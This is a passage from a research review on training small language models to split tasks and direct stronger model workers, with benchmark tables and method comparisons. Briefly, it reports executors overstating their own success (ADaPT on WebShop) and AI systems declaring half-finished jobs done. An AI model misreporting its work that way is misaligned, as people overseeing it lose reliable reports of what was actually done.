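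The largest improvement was on GSM Hard, a set of school math problems with awkward numbers, where the trained model's program scored 76.6% and AFlow's scored 52.0%. The program asks GPT-4o-mini for five pieces of Python code, runs them and returns the most common result. Python does the arithmetic, so GPT-4o-mini only has to set up the calculation correctly. The same program raised GPT-4o's score from 55.0% to 77.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 53.8% to 78.2%. The program worked about equally well with models it wasn't designed for, which suggests the small model found a general method rather than learning GPT-4o-mini's particular strengths.

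One workflow, for the multilingual mathematics problems in MGSM, does divide the work. It has the model translate each problem into English, then write code to solve it. But the division is the same for every problem, so the small model only had to discover it once, guided by validation scores.

### Splitting, choosing workers and handing on the planning

An orchestrator can succeed without being good at splitting tasks. It can choose workers well, request several attempts, or delegate the planning to a stronger worker. The Conductor delegated the planning on a programming problem about counting certain sections of a list. It assigned one worker to develop an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python. This division would suit almost any programming problem, and it left the difficult part of the planning, finding the algorithm, to a worker.

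In another workflow for the same problem, the Conductor prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to break the problem into subtasks and prompted the other two workers to follow Gemini's plan. Nielsen and colleagues call this "task abdication" and say they saw it frequently, but they don't report how often. On LiveCodeBench more generally, the Conductor learned to have Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 plan at a high level before GPT-5 wrote the final code.

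Handing the planning to a stronger model can be a good decision, especially since Lee and colleagues found that a small model's guidance can make a stronger executor do worse. But if a strong worker does the difficult planning, the Conductor's success still depends on a strong planner, even though a small model is nominally in charge.

Nielsen and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system. In one, they retrained the Conductor to choose workers and access lists but not write subtasks. Every worker instead received the same instruction to solve the user's question. The table gives the controlled scores in percent.

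| Benchmark | Best single worker | Conductor without subtasks | Full Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 85.3 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| MMLU | 91.5 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| RLPR | 39.6 | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 58.6 | 64.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, at least three quarters of the gain over the best worker remained without subtasks. The Conductor got most of its advantage there by choosing workers and letting them see one another's answers. But on LiveCodeBench, the subtasks accounted for over 80% of the gain. Its problems have long descriptions and many constraints, so workers may benefit more from specific instructions.

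Even the LiveCodeBench result measures more than splitting, because the missing subtasks include requests to check an answer, correct its format or plan the whole solution, as well as requests to solve one part of a problem. The researchers describe the Conductor's subtasks as sound even early in training. It later learned to use planners, share reasoning between workers and have answers checked, which looks more like learning to organise a team than learning to divide a problem.

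Another ablation kept the Conductor's workflows but assigned every subtask to GPT-5, which removes the benefit of choosing between workers. The unconstrained scores were as follows.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 alone | Conductor with only GPT-5 | Conductor with all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 32.8 | 33.5 | 37.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

On BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, directing several copies of GPT-5 was hardly better than using one, and nearly all of the gain came from adding other models. Some of that gain had little to do with reasoning, because GPT-5 often broke BigCodeBench's strict formatting rules, and in several cases the Conductor succeeded by having a much smaller Qwen model check the format at the end.

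Nielsen and colleagues also put GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Conductor's place without training them. When they could direct only the three strongest workers, both matched the Conductor on AIME and came within about a point of it on GPQA Diamond. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 scored 67.4% and Gemini 70.3%, compared with the Conductor's 83.9%. GPT-5 did much better on LiveCodeBench when it worked alone, scoring 82.9%.

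The researchers attribute the failures to the large models' mistaken ideas about which workers were good at which tasks. They prompted these models the same way as the Conductor. If the prompts also hid the workers' names, neither large model could have known which number stood for GPT-5, while the Conductor had learned this over thousands of attempts. In that case, the comparison shows the value of experience with a particular team, but it doesn't show that a 7B model is better than GPT-5 at splitting problems.

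The Conductor also had human help with its workflows, since its prompt contains four examples that the researchers selected from earlier training runs. A version trained without these examples scored 82.0% on MATH500 and 54.9% on LiveCodeBench, below the best single worker on each. Examples from other kinds of problems worked better than examples from the benchmarks used in training, perhaps because the Conductor couldn't copy them.

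### Scoring the splitter by itself

*Route-and-Reason* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a less ambitious system but provides the clearest separate test of splitting. The researchers trained one 7B model to write subtasks and another to assign each subtask to one of nine workers, which ranged from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Both 7B models first learned from examples, then took turns learning from outcome rewards while the other was held fixed.

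To score the splitting model alone, the researchers had Llama3-8B do every subtask. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on 100 tasks from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Untrained splitter | After training on examples | After outcome rewards as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 (writing programs) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| SCAN (translating commands) | 38 | 46 | 45 |
| MATH | 28 | 31 | 34 |
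| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69 | 75 | 72 |

Training on examples raised the average score by about five points, and adding outcome rewards didn't raise it further. The rewards helped a little on MATH and hurt a little on CommonsenseQA, but differences of three tasks in 100 could be chance. The best direct evidence here therefore suggests that a 7B model can learn to split tasks somewhat better, mostly from examples.

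The complete system scored 76.5% on MATH, more than twice what the same splitter scored with Llama3-8B. The tests used different numbers of problems, but a gap that large must come mostly from the workers and how the system used them. After training, the model that chose workers matched the reference choice for only 22% to 32% of subtasks, although a different choice could often have worked too. The reference choices were meant to be the cheapest suitable workers, and choosing a good enough worker may be easier than finding the cheapest one.

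The system cut the cost of paid model calls by an average of 87% compared with the most accurate alternative on each benchmark. It was more accurate than those alternatives on MATH and CommonsenseQA, but less accurate on P3 and SCAN.

Choosing among models' answers can be difficult even when the task isn't split. In *OrchSLM*, Zhang and Yao (2026) had seven small models answer whole questions independently, then tested rules for selecting one of the answers. On GPQA, at least one answer was correct for 78.5% of the questions, but the best rule selected a correct answer for only 43.3%. Accuracy usually peaked with three or four models, because each extra model added wrong answers as well as right ones. GPT-5, which wasn't trained for the role, had similar trouble directing the Conductor's workers. Averaged over four benchmarks, it scored 70.0% with the three strongest workers and 60.0% with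 all seven available.

None of these studies fully separates the Conductor's splits from its other decisions. One useful experiment would keep its choice of workers and access lists but replace its subtasks with the same three instructions for every problem: make a plan, solve the problem, check the answer. If the score hardly changed, tailoring the split to each problem would matter little. Another experiment would forbid workers from making plans, so the small model had to do all the splitting. For ToolOrchestra, an experimenter could have a different model rewrite each request while Orchestrator-8B still chose where to send it.

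### The need for answers that can be checked

All of these systems learned from problems with answers that software or another model could check. The Conductor's problems had known solutions or tests. Nie and colleagues used between 33 and 128 validation problems per benchmark, few enough that a company might write them by hand. But a company that wants to find out why its customers are leaving has no known answer to check a system's work against.

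Su and colleagues used somewhat more realistic tasks. They had language models invent about 4,000 of them in areas such as travel, medicine and finance, each with a simulated database and a reference sequence of actions. A run counted as successful if it left the database in the right state, changed the right records and gave the user the required information. For questions with short written answers, GPT-5 judged whether they were answered correctly.

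They also removed any invented task that language models failed to solve in eight attempts. This helps exclude impossible tasks, but it also excludes tasks that become solvable only with an unusually good split. Rewards in general have a similar limitation, because if none of the small model's proposed workflows succeeds, the model gets no indication of which came closest.

Long tasks would make this kind of training much more expensive. The trained Conductor's workflows cost about 2.4 cents each under the controlled limits, so at that price its 51,200 training workflows would have cost around $1,200. If each workflow were a long project costing $20, the same number would cost about a million dollars, and each would still produce only one reward for all its subtasks together.

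## Can feedback and checking repair a weak planner's split?

A small planner that has not been trained for a task will sometimes split it badly. This matters less if the system can catch and fix the mistake during the work, which depends largely on whether the mistake causes a visible error.

### How a split goes wrong

The table lists five common faults. Each can cause an obvious failure in one task and a plausible wrong answer in another.

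| Fault | When execution exposes it | When nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| A missing step | The hand can't pick up block A because C is still on it | The executor finds the teams, the scores and the leader, but not the field goals |
| A wrong relation between steps | The hand can't move block B because A is already on top | The search correctly finds the mother when the question concerned the father |
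| A subtask that makes no sense alone | The executor replies that it doesn't know who "he" is | The executor guesses |
| An irrelevant subtask | The executor can't do it and the run stalls | The executor does it, wasting time or changing something it shouldn't |
| Stopping too early | A program fails its tests | The system buys a product that meets half the requirements |

Many of these faults are easy to see in puzzles and simulated households because the environment blocks impossible actions. They are harder to see in question answering, since a search tool will return a correct answer to the wrong question. Missing steps and early stopping are especially hard to detect, because there may be no failed action to react to. Chen and colleagues' list of typical failures of AI systems on long tasks includes declaring a half-finished job done.

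### Splitting again after a failure

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, designed a procedure that splits a task only after the executor has failed at it.

1. The executor tries the whole task and reports either "task completed" or "task failed".
2. If it failed, the planner divides the task into a few subtasks, usually three to five, joined by AND (all must succeed) or OR (one is enough).
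3. Each subtask goes back to step 1, down to a fixed maximum depth.
4. The software combines the results using AND or OR and reports whether the task succeeded.

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk. The planner first splits this into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the executor can't find a mug, the planner splits only that subtask, into looking on the countertop, in the cabinet or in the drawer.

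The table shows success rates in percent with GPT-3.5 as both planner and executor. TextCraft is a text game about making Minecraft items, in which some ingredients must be made first.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Executor alone, several tries | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| One fixed plan | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

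Extra attempts don't explain ADaPT's lead, because retrying alone helped little or not at all. The fixed plan nearly halved success on WebShop, where one subtask that is too hard can make the whole plan fail.

ADaPT helped every model tested, but it helped the weakest one less. On TextCraft, where each model both planned and executed, it raised GPT-4's success rate by up to 37 points and that of LLaMA-2 70B, the weakest of the four models, by up to 15. Weak executors improved a lot when GPT-3.5 did the planning. LLaMA-2 70B's success rate rose from 20.4% alone to 43.3% on a set of ALFWorld tasks. A GPT-3.5 executor whose prompt showed only basic skills, with no examples of complete tasks, went from 3.3% to 41.7%. Prasad and colleagues didn't test LLaMA as a planner for GPT-3.5.

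These results fit what the procedure can repair, which is subtasks that are too big for the executor. Even a good planner can't always foresee that problem. However, once the subtasks succeed, the software counts the whole task as done without checking the original goal again, so a plan with a missing step can pass.

ADaPT also relies on the executor's own report of success. On ALFWorld and TextCraft, those reports overstated success only slightly. On WebShop, where a product can partly match a request, the reported success rate was over 30 points too high, so ADaPT stopped on some tasks that needed further splitting.

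### Replanning one subtask at a time

A system can also revise the split itself. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Task-Decoupled Planning, in which a supervisor writes a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. A second planner then works out how to do each subtask, and an executor carries it out. The planner and executor see only the subtask's description, the results it depends on and the actions taken on it so far, so the supervisor is instructed to write descriptions that are clear without the rest of the context.

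If something unexpected happens, the system replans only the current subtask. In one example, there was no return flight from Peoria to Colorado Springs on the planned date, so the system looked for other transport and left the hotel search unchanged. After each batch of subtasks, the supervisor reviews the graph and can add new subtasks or remove or reword unfinished ones. It could add a missing step, but only if it detected that the step was missing.

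The table compares this method with an agent that chooses one action at a time and with an untrained version of Plan-and-Act, Erdogan and colleagues' system. The HotpotQA column gives accuracy in percent. Scores on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple experiments, are out of 100 and include partial credit. The last column gives the percentage of TravelPlanner itineraries that met every requirement, such as the budget and room type.

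| Model and method | HotpotQA | ScienceWorld | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, step by step | 72 | 58.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Plan-and-Act | 57 | 45.4 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Task-Decoupled | 73 | 56.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 73 | 50.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, Plan-and-Act | 48 | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, Task-Decoupled | 69 | 53.2 | 0 |

Task-Decoupled Planning clearly beat Plan-and-Act on the first two benchmarks. It also wrote about 82% fewer tokens on HotpotQA and 70% to 75% fewer on ScienceWorld. It did about as well as the step-by-step agent, but the token comparison doesn't include that agent.

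On TravelPlanner, Li and colleagues' method produced one fully correct itinerary in 120 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and none with GPT-4o. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it satisfied 32.5% of the user's individual requirements, while the other methods satisfied 15% at most. Some of the failures probably occurred because the flight and hotel share a budget, so a repair to one subtask can spoil another. Li and colleagues used the same model for every role and tested no small models, so their results don't show whether a weak supervisor could manage the graph of subtasks.

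### Letting outside checkers reject plans

Kambhampati and colleagues don't trust a language model to notice its own mistakes, so in their LLM-Modulo proposal, separate programs check each plan the model suggests. If any program finds a fault, the software adds a description of the fault to the prompt and asks the model for another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes every required check or the system runs out of attempts. Any plan the system returns is therefore correct as far as the programs can check, but it may not return one.

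With a plan-checking program and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in a parcel-delivery domain, but only about 10% in the disguised version of Blocksworld. The checker was just as accurate on the disguised version, but the model seldom proposed a plan worth correcting.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to an easier version of TravelPlanner, in which the prompt already contains the flights, hotels and restaurants. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from 0% to 5.0%, and GPT-4-Turbo's from 4.4% to 20.6%. The older model with checkers beat the newer one without them by nine itineraries to eight, but it needed the whole set of checkers. Its success rate was 1.1% when only the format was checked, 1.6% with only the user's requirements, and 2.8% with only common-sense rules.

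*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up that compared three newer models and added the Natural Plan tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, first without checkers and then with up to ten rounds of checking.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
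| Trips | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meetings | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendars | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

With checkers, GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o working alone on all four tasks. But on the hardest problems of each kind, GPT-4o-mini gained the least of the three models. It solved none of the 200 ten-city trips with or without checkers, while checkers raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total from 8 to 15. Checking makes up for a planner's frequent errors only if the planner sometimes produces a right answer.

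Making several suggestions at once can also help a weak planner. When GPT-4o-mini proposed several schedules in each round of the calendar task, its success rate rose to 87.4%, close to Claude's 88.8% with one proposal per round. Telling GPT-4o-mini only that a time didn't work was consistently less effective than giving reasons, but giving just the first reason worked about as well as giving all of them.

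These gains came under very favorable conditions, because the checkers were the benchmarks' own grading programs. In effect, the system could keep submitting answers until one passed.

### What a checker has to know

A Blocksworld checker needs the formal rules or a simulator that can try the actions, and an itinerary checker needs prices, timetables and the traveller's requirements. A language model can help write these checkers. After people told GPT-4-Turbo what each one should check and which data it could use, it wrote checkers for budgets, room types and cuisines, which needed only small corrections.

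Someone still has to decide what to check, which can be as hard as planning. In the meetings task, the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but the checker only confirmed that each planned meeting was feasible. A plan that left out a friend for no reason would pass, even though it has the missing-step fault.

Checking is harder when the plan is a list of subtasks for other models. For the company that wants to know why customers are leaving, a program could confirm that every subtask has an executor and the right data. But it would need some information about why customers leave to detect that no subtask covers the recent price rise.

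### Asking a stronger model for advice

A stronger model can supply some of this judgement where nobody can write a checker. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) paired Gemini 3 Flash, which did the work, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could read the record so far and recommend next steps. Flash, the cheaper model, stayed in control throughout. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over three runs.

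| Who decides when to ask | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Flash works alone) | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| Fixed rule: ask once, at the start | 24.0 | 24.0 | 70.0 |
| The cheaper model itself | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| Chance | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| A trained controller | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Nobody (Pro does all the work) | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

When the choice was left to the cheaper model, it requested advice only 0.41 to 0.61 times per task on average, mostly in the final third of the work. It still gained 9 to 15 points.

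The trained controller is a small table of rules, not a language model. It looks at how far the work has got, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the system has already asked for advice. It learned when to ask from the reward

G = Y − κN,

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations and κ is the price of each. On SWE-bench Verified, it asked 2.8 times per task and recovered about two thirds of the gap between the two models, at just under half the cost of using Pro throughout. Asking at random times about as often recovered less than a quarter. A simpler rule, which was to ask near the start, before finishing and when progress stalled, reached 41.3% there and tied with the controller on Terminal-Bench.

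Of these, advice at the start is the closest to having the strong model plan the task, and it helped least, slightly lowering the score on τ²-Bench. More than half of the controller's consultations on SWE-bench Verified came just before the cheaper model submitted its work, when the adviser could review it. This agrees with the results for DaSLaM, whose planner did much better on hard exam questions once it could see the executor's first attempt. However, the experiment doesn't test splitting alone, because the adviser could comment on anything, including the code.

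Advice also helps only if the weaker model acts on it. In 58% of the controller's remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified, the main problem was that the weaker model ignored relevant input. A language model sorted these failures, and people confirmed a sample of them. The share was under 7% on τ²-Bench, which uses customer-service conversations. Mistakes in those conversations seldom produce an error message, so a rule that asked for advice only after an error would have missed many of the moments when asking was useful.

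### Can a weak model recognise a bad split?

All of these methods need a way to detect the fault: a failed action, a checking program, a stronger model or the planner itself. Using the planner takes the fewest resources, but the evidence for relying on it is poor. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they have outside information.

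Kambhampati and colleagues describe a test of whether checking is easier than planning for GPT-4. The task was graph colouring, which means colouring points so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers and tried again, its score fell because it rejected some correct colourings.

That result is from 2023, and newer models can do better at some kinds of checking. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B was very good at finding the first invalid step in a plan it hadn't written. It was much worse at naming facts that every successful plan must make true, which is closer to what spotting a missing subtask requires.

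None of these studies tests whether a weak model can tell if another model's split of an everyday task is usable. A researcher could test this by deleting a step from some working splits, changing a relation between steps in others, and asking models of different sizes to find the fault. If small models were much better at finding faults than at writing splits, one small model could propose several splits and another could choose among them.
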